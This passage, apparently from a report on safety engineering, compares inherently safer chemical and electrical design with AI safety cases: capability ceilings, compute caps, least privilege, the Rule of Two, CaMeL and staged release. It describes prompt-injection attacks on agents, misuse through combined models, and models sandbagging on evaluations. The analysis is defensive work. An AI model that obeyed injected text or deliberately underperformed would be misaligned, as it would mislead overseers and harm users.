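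A safeguard designed for one accident may not help in another. In 2008 a vessel burst near a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in West Virginia, killing two people. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, credit the debris shield and water cannons around the tank with preventing something far worse. The engineers had installed them because their risk assessment listed a nearby explosion and fire. The shield would be no use if the tank's own contents burst it, whereas storing less of the chemical would limit the release in either case.

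Hendershot also describes an accident caused by an unidentified hazard. For more than 20 years, operators at a chemical plant had left a heated pipe full of liquid waste after each transfer. One weekend a steam regulator failed and overheated the pipe. Water in the waste then promoted a decomposition reaction that nobody had known about, and the pipe burst in an empty building. After learning of the reaction, the company made changes that included telling operators to drain or blow out heated pipes after every transfer. But if operators had always emptied the pipe to avoid leaving hazardous material in it, they would have prevented the burst without knowing about the reaction.

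Hendershot insists that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that engineers must evaluate it separately for each one. Inherently safer design still offers some general protection, because keeping only a small stock of a hazardous material limits the harm from a release even when nobody has identified its cause. A small stock doesn't protect against a dangerous property of some other material that nobody thought to keep in small quantities.

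### Limiting the energy in a circuit

Kletz first called his approach "intrinsically safer". According to CEP, he and others changed the adverb because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for certain equipment. That equipment works on much the same principle. A spark can ignite a flammable gas only if it delivers enough energy, so engineers build circuits that can't deliver that much, even when they break.

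*Explosive Atmospheres* (2024), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reproduces the 2023 text of IEC 60079-11, the international standard for these circuits. The designer starts with the gas that might be present. The standard has one equipment group for mines, where the gas is methane, and three for other places, where the typical gases are propane, ethylene and hydrogen. A spark of about 20 microjoules (millionths of a joule) can ignite hydrogen mixed with air, while methane needs roughly 300.

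Next, the designer limits what the power supply can deliver. A common device is a diode safety barrier, which sits outside the area with the gas. Its diodes cap the voltage, a resistor caps the current, and a fuse protects the diodes from overload. The circuit can also store energy and release it suddenly, so the designer has to limit that too. For a capacitance C at voltage V, and an inductance L carrying current I, the stored energies are

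E = ½CV² and E = ½LI²

(here L is inductance, not loss). A capacitance of 1 microfarad at 5 volts stores 12.5 microjoules, which is below the 20 microjoules that would ignite hydrogen. But the standard generally requires a safety factor of 1.5, which the assessor can apply to the voltage. At 7.5 volts the same capacitance stores 28 microjoules, because energy rises with the square of voltage, so the design fails this rough check. With half the capacitance it would store 14 microjoules and pass.

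A real spark doesn't pass all the stored energy to the gas, so assessors rely on tables of permitted values or on a test. The test apparatus repeatedly makes and breaks the circuit between tungsten wires and a cadmium disc, inside a chamber of explosive gas. The assessor can obtain the safety factor of 1.5 by filling the chamber with a mixture that ignites more easily, instead of raising the voltage. The standard treats ignition by hot components separately, with limits on temperature and power.

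The last step is to assume faults. At the highest level of protection, "ia", the circuit must remain safe with any two countable faults, which are failures of parts that meet the standard's construction rules. Level "ib" allows for one such fault and "ic" for none. The assessor assumes that parts that don't meet the rules may all fail at once. For "ia", the factor of 1.5 applies with up to one countable fault and drops to 1.0 with two. American mining regulators have their own two-fault criteria, which *Intrinsically Safe Systems* (Calder, Snyder and Burr, 2018) compares with the international standards.

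If a circuit has 30 parts that can each fail in one way, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs of faults. The designer doesn't need to predict which pair will occur, because the circuit has to be safe with the worst one. This is a much stronger requirement than considering the likely failures. Safety still depends on the gas, since a circuit that is safe in methane may ignite hydrogen, and on there being no more than two such faults.

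It also depends on counting all the energy. The 2023 edition added a requirement to consider sparks from single lithium cells below 4.5 volts that can deliver a high current. It also clarified that assessors determining how hot a catalytic gas sensor gets must include the heat from the chemical reaction on its surface. That heat comes from the gas, so limits on the electrical supply alone would not account for it.

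### Limiting what reaches the body

Electrical engineers protect people in a similar way by using extra-low voltage. The current through a body equals the voltage divided by the body's resistance. Suppose the resistance is 2,000 ohms with dry skin and 500 ohms with wet skin. Then 60 volts drives 30 milliamps through the dry person, and 15 volts drives the same current through the wet one. A comparison of standards from IEEE 802, a committee that writes network standards, lists the same two voltages as limits for direct current, with 60 volts for dry places without large areas of contact and 15 volts elsewhere.

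IEC 62368-1, the safety standard for computers, televisions and similar equipment, extends the idea to other forms of energy. Its forerunner was ECMA-287, a standard from the European computer industry. Safety standards had historically been sets of rules that grew out of incidents, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design, but ECMA-287 defined a hazard as an energy source that exceeds what the human body can withstand. Electronic Design's *62368-1 safety standard* describes the resulting three-block model, in which a safeguard sits between an energy source and a part of the body. The energy may be electrical, thermal, kinetic or radiated.

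The standard sorts energy sources into three classes. A person may feel class 1 energy, but it shouldn't hurt. Class 2 energy can hurt but isn't expected to injure, and class 3 energy can injure. For an ordinary user, the standard requires one safeguard against class 2 sources, and either two safeguards or one reinforced safeguard against class 3 sources. A steady electrical source is in class 1 if it supplies no more than 60 volts of direct current, or no more than 2 milliamps at a higher voltage. *Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment* (2015), guidance from the standards body IEC, puts inherently safe design first among the protective measures and links it to the class 1 limits.

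This leaves the designer with much less to predict. If every exposed terminal is in class 1, the designer doesn't have to imagine all the ways a user might touch one. But someone first had to determine which forms of energy to measure and how they injure people.

### When the limit is on the wrong quantity

A lithium button battery supplies 3 volts, a twentieth of the 60-volt limit. If a small child swallows one and it lodges in the gullet, the moist tissue connects its terminals. The current is too weak to give a dangerous shock, but it splits water at the negative terminal and produces hydroxide, an alkali found in drain cleaner. This can cause severe burns within two hours, and some children have died.

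The amount of hydroxide depends on current multiplied by time. If 2 milliamps flow for two hours, the charge is 0.002 × 7,200 = 14.4 coulombs. Dividing by the Faraday constant, 96,485 coulombs per mole, gives about 0.00015 moles of hydroxide. In a millilitre of fluid, that would give a pH of about 13 before the tissue neutralised any of it. So even a current within the class 1 limit can burn if it flows for long enough in the wrong place. A lower shock limit would be the wrong remedy. IEC 62368-1 has a separate requirement for these batteries: manufacturers must make the battery compartment hard for a child to open. Nobody could have written that requirement before recognising the hazard.

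Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a substitution that went wrong. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive, or flammable hydrocarbons. Manufacturers introduced CFCs in the 1930s to eliminate these hazards, as Hendershot recounts, and by the measures they were using, they succeeded. But the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields the ground from that light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, some forty years after the switch.

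A small stock in each refrigerator would not have solved this problem. Hendershot mentions modern refrigerators that use as little as 120 grams of isobutane, a flammable hydrocarbon. The limit makes sense for fire, because a fire in one kitchen can draw only on the gas in that kitchen. For damage to the ozone layer, what counts is the total that all refrigerators release, and 120 grams of a CFC in each of 100 million refrigerators would come to 12,000 tonnes. A bound on each unit is a bound on the total only if someone also limits the number of units. (An AI developer who caps one capability faces the same problem if the harm comes through another capability or builds up over many uses.)

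Dow's phosgene project greatly reduced the poison hazard to neighbours, but it also introduced a substance that damages the ozone layer. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the engineers chose Freon 114, a CFC, as a cooling fluid to keep water out of the process.

### When shrinking one stock moves the risk elsewhere

Engineers also object that a smaller stock may only move the danger elsewhere. A plant with a small tank needs more deliveries, and each delivery involves a journey and a connection that may leak. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of waterworks that replace chlorine with bleach. People near the waterworks are safer, but the bleach factory may need more chlorine, so its neighbours may bear the risk instead.

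Take a plant that uses 1,000 tonnes of a toxic liquid a year. It can fill a 50-tonne tank 20 times or a 1-tonne tank 1,000 times. Suppose each filling has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak that empties the full tank:

50-tonne tank: 20 × 1/100,000 × 50 = 0.01 tonnes a year

1-tonne tank: 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 = 0.01 tonnes a year

A 1-tonne tank that leaks fifty times as often as a 50-tonne tank has the same expected release, because each leak is a fiftieth of the size. Whether the small tank is an improvement depends on how harm grows with quantity. If 1 tonne would disperse within the fence and 50 tonnes would reach a town, the small tank is clearly better. If 1 tonne is enough to kill everyone nearby, the small tank is worse. This calculation leaves out accidents on the road, which would count further against the small tank. The case for a small stock is therefore strongest when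 the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, and much weaker when the aim is to reduce the average loss.

Some designs avoid the trade-off. Hendershot describes a European company that replaced many tonnes of stored phosgene with a unit that made the gas only when the next process needed it. Another company built its plant beside its supplier of ethylene oxide, a flammable and toxic gas, and received it by pipeline, which eliminated the storage tank and the shipments.

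Where no such design exists, defenders of the approach reply that engineers must compare whole life cycles. Sandia National Laboratories teaches that the comparison should cover all hazards from manufacture through transport, storage and use to disposal, including any transfer of risk from one group to another. This is the right answer to the objection, and a safety case that claims credit for shrinking a hazard should include such a comparison. But the comparison still depends on a list of hazards, because engineers can compare only those they know about. A refrigerator maker in the 1930s could have followed every refrigerant from the factory to the scrapyard and still have chosen CFCs, because nobody yet knew that they damage the ozone layer.

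## Capping what an AI system is able to do

A capability ceiling is AI's closest equivalent to Kletz's small stock of cyclohexane. A system can't misuse an ability it lacks, even if every other safeguard fails. But a model's abilities can't be read off a gauge like the contents of a tank. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a model can do only after training it. A developer who wants to count a ceiling as a safeguard must therefore either infer from tests that the model is below it or cap something easier to measure, such as the computation used in training.

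### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the version based on tests an inability argument. Its conclusion is that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction. The paper compares this to knowing that a diamond is safe because the robber is an infant.

The argument starts with a red team, a group of people who look for ways to make a system do harm. They list strategies that users, or the system itself, could use to bring about the unacceptable outcome. For example, if the outcome is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own, one strategy is to spread across the internet and make a great deal of money.

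Trying out the strategy would be dangerous, so the red team designs safe "proxy tasks". In the example, the system has to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The developer assumes that a system that can't do this can't carry out the whole strategy.

The developer then has to show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of people doing those tasks. Failure is evidence that the system lacks the ability only if fine-tuning would have revealed it, and Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when that holds. The system must also keep failing for as long as it is in use, even though it may learn from its conversations and users may modify it.

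All of this concerns only the strategies on the list. To reach the broad conclusion, the developer also needs the premise that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the system at finding harmful strategies. Clymer and colleagues include this premise because "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors".

This premise is easier to defend than a claim that the list is complete, because if a harm requires a malicious person to think of it, the red team only has to think of about as much as the attackers do. But it works only for harms that someone intends. An accident can happen without anyone thinking of it first. In Hendershot's example, the operators' heated pipe burst because of a reaction that nobody was trying to discover. For accidents, the inability argument covers little beyond what the red team listed.

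Capping an AI system's abilities can protect against some unidentified hazards if the system is weak enough. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, meaning that the system fails even much easier versions of the listed dangerous tasks. Such a system probably can't carry out many unlisted harmful strategies either, because most elaborate harms take planning and technical skill. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. But the argument is strongest for the systems people least want to use. Clymer and colleagues expected it to fail for any system that could automate half of all cognitive work, since such a system would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

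### A cyber safety case, two years on

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. The developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps someone with technical skills but no security training to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The developer measures how well people at each skill level do, then checks that the AI doesn't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

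Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If the system can't enable these, it is unlikely to enable anything harder. This shortcut would work well if all harms required differing amounts of the same ability, but an unlisted harm may need less of it than any listed harm, or may need a different ability.

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues divides all cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, but provides tests only for the conventional ones. For novel attacks, the developer promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. For unlisted hazards, the safety case therefore relies on detection and shutdown rather than on the system's inability to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could come faster than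 anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They call doubt about whether an analysis is complete perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

Even the conventional half no longer works for the leading models. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Anthropic released it in June with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also cites safeguards as the reason for opening the November version to all users. Clymer and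 colleagues would call this a control argument, because it depends on the restrictions working and not on the model being unable to cause serious damage.

OpenAI is in a similar position. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A developer could still make the 2024 argument for a small or old model, but its first sub-claim would be false or at best unproven for a leading model in late 2026.

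### Why a test gives only a lower bound

If a model passes a test, it has the ability. If it fails, either the ability is missing or the testers didn't bring it out. Write s for the best score the testers obtained, c for the best score anyone could obtain from the same model, and T for the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. Leaving aside luck, s is never more than c. The safety case needs c < T, so it has to show that

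s + g < T

where g is an upper limit on the gap between c and s. Developers can leave a buffer below T to allow for g, but its size has to be a guess, because part of the gap comes from methods that nobody has invented yet.

The gap between what a test measures and what a model can do can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested a Google model on a set of school mathematics problems. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the model got 18% right. The same model got 57% right when the examples were rewritten to show the reasoning step by step. Anyone who had tested it a year earlier would have reported the lower figure.

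Training a model to refuse can hide ability too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the September version, says that refusals tended to lower the model's scores on several biology tests, so the company ran those tests on an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Goemans and colleagues note that a model might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly, though they thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

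A model's abilities can also grow after release, as users connect it to search engines, databases and other software, fine-tune it on data the developer doesn't have, or let it compute for longer on each problem. The developer can repeat the tests and withdraw the model only if it has kept the weights secure, which is why Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model, whose weights are published, may need more foresight. Lee and colleagues describe a further problem for companies that build products on someone else's model. The supplier may update the model without telling anyone, leaving the company with test results for a model it no longer uses.

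### A randomised trial of one hazard

Test scores can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in practice. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.22. That doesn't mean a beginner using the model could do a virologist's work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through five tasks modelling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. It used a harmless research virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters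 that normally block dangerous biology. The people judging the samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and usually got further through the steps of each task. Pooling the results afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

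So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The models are also more than a year old, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Still, a randomised, blinded trial in which people handle real cells is much better evidence than a benchmark, and this one makes a very large effect from those models unlikely.

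The 153-person study provides strong evidence about only one hazard, and it could do so because that hazard had already been identified. The investigators knew which skills to test and what counted as success, including the proportion of cells that had to be alive. Nobody can run such a study on a harm that nobody has described. The result also doesn't imply that other harms are less likely. The novices struggled partly because the models gave them wrong DNA sequences and partly because laboratory work is hard to learn from text, and neither obstacle protects against a harm carried out entirely on a computer.

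### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its leading models as past CB-1 but argues that they fall short of CB-2. This is one of the few cases in which a developer still argues that a leading model lacks a dangerous ability.

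The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the higher threshold, CB-2, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, which is close to the old wording, and had said its decision on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. The new definition may well be better, but a reviewer who finds "below CB-2" in two successive documents should check that it means the same thing in both.

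For Mythos 5.1, the evidence came largely from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. None has yet rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading expert. They found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes only a specialist would catch, such as doses that turned out to be guesses.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, did somewhat better. Teams of scientists used it for 16 hours on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2.

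In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the conclusion but doubts the method. He complains that Anthropic never stated which result would have triggered the threshold. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' failings and cause a step change, and he is not convinced these tests would catch it in advance.

That objection is serious because the case for being below CB-2 is mostly a list of weaknesses. The tests show that the weaknesses exist, but not how hard they would be to remove. If a second program that checks doses made up for one of the most important failings, the system's practical ability could jump between rounds of tests. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its August argument about misaligned AI. According to Axios, the company also said in that report that it was less confident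 in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains.

### Ceilings that name no harm

A cap on the computation used for training is like the energy limit on a mine circuit, in that nobody has to describe a harm in order to set it. Existing laws use the number of arithmetic operations in training to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither law forbids training above its threshold.

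Some proposals would cap the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, suggests a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a much stricter draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about a fiftieth of Aguirre's training limit and 20 times MIRI's.

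A cap on training computation limits abilities nobody has thought of along with the rest, which is an advantage over a red team's list. But whoever sets the cap has to guess how much computation makes a model dangerous, and that amount changes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the requirement would halve six times, and 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what took 6.4 × 10²⁵ at the start, or about three times the computation used to train GPT-4. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods. A cap on training also does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

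Another option is to build narrow systems, which do one kind of task. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can't break into a bank or befriend a lonely teenager, so narrowness eliminates whole classes of hazard without anyone having to list them, but it doesn't limit how bad the remaining hazards are. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) took a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

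*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to have broad knowledge but no goals of its own and little ability to act. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If the design works, it would prevent harms that depend on a system pursuing a plan over time, including plans nobody has imagined.

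The Scientist AI design would not prevent harm by people who act on the system's answers. A user could also repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out and report the result, and the person and the system together would then behave much like an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. Someone would then have to specify what counts as harm, which requires the foresight that the design otherwise does not depend on.

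### Many limited systems together

Tests and caps usually apply to one model at a time. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at an attack. Testers who run it ten times will probably see it fail every time. But if 500 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. Running many copies helps this much only when success is easy to recognise, as with a break-in. Making 500 attempts is much less useful for a research plan that someone must test in a laboratory.

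Aguirre's limit on running a system is one of the few ceilings that restrict how many copies of a system can run, but it is loose. A model that uses a trillion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token (a short piece of text). At the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, it could produce 50 million tokens per second, enough for 500,000 copies each writing 100 tokens per second, though real hardware would manage fewer.

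Different models can also make up for each other's limits. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, split harmful tasks into parts. They gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weak model that doesn't. The pair succeeded much more often than either did alone. A developer could have honestly argued that the weak model was unable to do the harmful tasks, but that inability would have given no protection once the strong model was available.

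Clymer and colleagues concede that their arguments are generally impractical for large collections of AI systems. They suggest assessing small groups first and then looking for harmful interactions between the groups, which means making another list, this time of possible interactions.

### Harms that need little ability

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning the user's sentences into questions without understanding them. Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. If a program with a few simple rules can draw someone in like that, any cap strict enough to rule out emotional dependence would also make a chatbot not worth using.

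Flattery is a similar hazard, because a model needs no dangerous skill to agree with people too readily. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users. The harm to most users may be small, but a chatbot with 100 million users that made one in a thousand of them seriously dependent would affect 100,000 people. A red team looking for routes to weapons or break-ins would have no reason to test for flattery.

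Deliberate misuse doesn't depend on the strongest models either. In a threat report, Anthropic (2026) described the most notable misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. All of it involved models below the Fable and Mythos class, except for one case of illicit distillation (training one model on another's answers). A ceiling set just below Mythos would therefore have allowed the models used in all the other cases. The report doesn't show that the stronger models are safer, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and with tighter safeguards.

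Capping a model's capability can make some harms worse, because a weaker model makes more mistakes about drug doses or wiring. Flattery, dependence and bad advice do little harm each time, but the harm adds up over a very large number of uses. A developer who wants to limit such harms without knowing which will occur has to limit how many people use the system, or how long it runs before someone notices the harm.

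## Limiting what an AI system can reach and how many people use it

A developer who can't cap a model's abilities can still limit what it can access. This is an application of least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among eight design principles for computers shared by many people. An airline booking clerk, for example, needs to make and cancel reservations but not to print the full passenger list.

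Their reasoning suits unidentified hazards well. Proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error without that proof. A companion principle makes "no access" the default. The designers of a large system will always overlook some files. Under this default, an overlooked file stays closed and whoever needs it will soon complain, whereas perhaps nobody would notice if it had been left open.

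### Restrictions for an agent

An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete records, even if an ambiguous request, a bug or an attacker's instruction leads it to try. It can still leak the records it reads.

Isolated execution contains an agent by running its code on a disposable machine that holds copies of the files and has no connection to anything else. This works only while the isolation holds, and the isolation failed at OpenAI in 2026, in incidents that a later section describes.

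A spending limit caps losses as a small storage tank does, and is just as weak if it applies only to each payment separately. With a $200 limit per payment, the agent in the earlier example could still lose up to $20.4 million in the 5.1 days before the company stopped it. If the company also capped total payments at $5,000 in any 24 hours, it could lose at most $30,000 through payments, whatever the fault, because six such periods cover 5.1 days.

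The company can require a person's approval before the agent does anything that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. But people have limited attention. If 1% of the agent's 20,000 daily tasks need approval and each takes two minutes to check properly, the 200 checks take 6.7 hours, a full day's work for one person. At 10%, the company would need ten people, but it may well rely on one who approves requests ten times as fast without checking them properly.

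A company can lose most of this protection by letting an agent use an employee's login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Restrictions of this kind also help against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An assistant that summarises email, for instance, may obey a command in a spam message. Developers can train models to resist such commands, or they can filter out suspicious text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, call filtering an arms race that guarantees nothing, because attackers respond to each new detector by finding a way around it.

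Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can do after an attack fools it. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

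Suppose a spam message tells an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to private mail, or needs the user to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. The developer doesn't need to predict how the attacker will word the message.

The rule covers less than least privilege does, and Meta presents it as a supplement. It is not meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's examples, a coding agent that works on live internal systems but reads only data from trusted authors, satisfies the rule but could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta also warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

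### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. A "privileged" language model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short Python program to carry out the request.

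An interpreter then runs the program. At the summarising step, it passes the notes to a "quarantined" model, which can't use the agent's tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call, such as one that allows private data to go only to people permitted to read it.

If an attacker has hidden a command in the notes telling the agent to send other files to a stranger, the privileged model never sees it. The command may fool the quarantined model, but the result is only a bad summary, because the program contains no step that sends other files. The agent's tool calls can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, a guarantee that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the agent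 takes, but it can't add a branch.

Unlike a test, this guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in their experiments even without CaMeL, but they warn that attacks stronger than those in the benchmark might succeed.

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, partly because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks for teams of agents and found that CaMeL cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

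Those figures are for CaMeL without any policies. Garby and colleagues reran it with two models on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With policy checks off, one model completed 67% of the tasks and the other 71%. With the checks on, each completed 37.5%, and CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, but the drop is large. About two-thirds of the attack scenarios needed a tool call that the program would never contain. Separating the two models generally stops those attacks without any policy, and the policies are meant to stop the remaining third.

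CaMeL can stop one kind of attack only by refusing the task. If a user tells the agent to make whatever payment is listed in a certain file, and an attacker alters the file, the agent is following the user's instruction when it pays the attacker. A policy that blocks this payment also blocks legitimate ones.

A safety case that relies on CaMeL also has to show that the interpreter tracks every value correctly. Garby and colleagues describe leaks that CaMeL's tracking misses, and note that it has no mathematical proof of soundness like the one they give for their own system.

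### Where these restrictions depend on foresight

None of these rules needs a list of attacks or errors, but someone has to decide which acts are dangerous or irreversible. For example, an agent can leak private data by opening a web page, because the address it requests can carry the data to whoever runs the site. A designer who classed all web browsing as reading would miss this risk. Meta's example travel assistant therefore may not visit addresses it has constructed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies partly because choosing them would have meant "arbitrary choices among many possibilities".

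Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. An agent that may read unpublished sales figures and edit a public web page can publish the figures in two permitted steps. An agent with 40 permitted actions has 780 possible pairs of actions and 9,880 possible sets of three. An assessor of a mine circuit can calculate which pair of faults gives the worst spark, but no such calculation exists for the most harmful pair of actions.

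Rules that check one act at a time are especially weak here. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for being local in time and lacking an explicit language for rules about a whole run. For example, it would be awkward to require an agent to eventually close every temporary account it opens.

The same problem arises between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built teams in which every agent ran CaMeL, and some attacks still succeeded because text that one agent had treated as untrusted data reached the next agent as an instruction. On average, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. When they made the agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded, but completion of professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. The fix reduces performance only slightly, but someone first had to notice that the guarantee for one agent didn't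 extend to a team.

### Staged access as a limit on exposure

Restrictions on tools and files do little against harms from ordinary, permitted acts, such as flattering a user. Staged access limits these harms too, because fewer people are exposed to the system. How much it helps depends on how the company finds out that something is wrong.

At full release, the agent with 20,000 tasks a day causes about two harmful events a day. If the company first releases it to 5% of users, and these users are typical, the agent does 1,000 tasks a day and causes one harmful event every ten days. Let k be the number of events the company must see before it recognises the fault, and d the further delay in days before it stops the agent. Then

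expected harmful events = k + f × n × d

where f is the number of harmful events per task and n the number of tasks per day, as before. Staging reduces only the part that contains n.

| When the company stops the agent | Events at full release | Events at 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed 5.1 days | 10.2 | 0.51 |
| As soon as ten events have occurred | 10, over 5 days | 10, over 100 days |
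| When ten events have come to light, each after 30 days | 70, over 35 days | 13, over 130 days |

Releasing a system to only 5% of users at first cuts the harm by a factor of 20 if detection takes a fixed time. If the company needs to see ten events to detect the problem, about ten people are harmed either way, and detection just takes longer. Staged release helps a great deal with delayed harm, because at full release many more events happen while the first ones are still hidden. It helps just as much with harm that strikes everyone at once, because nobody can react between the first event and the last, and only 5% of users are exposed.

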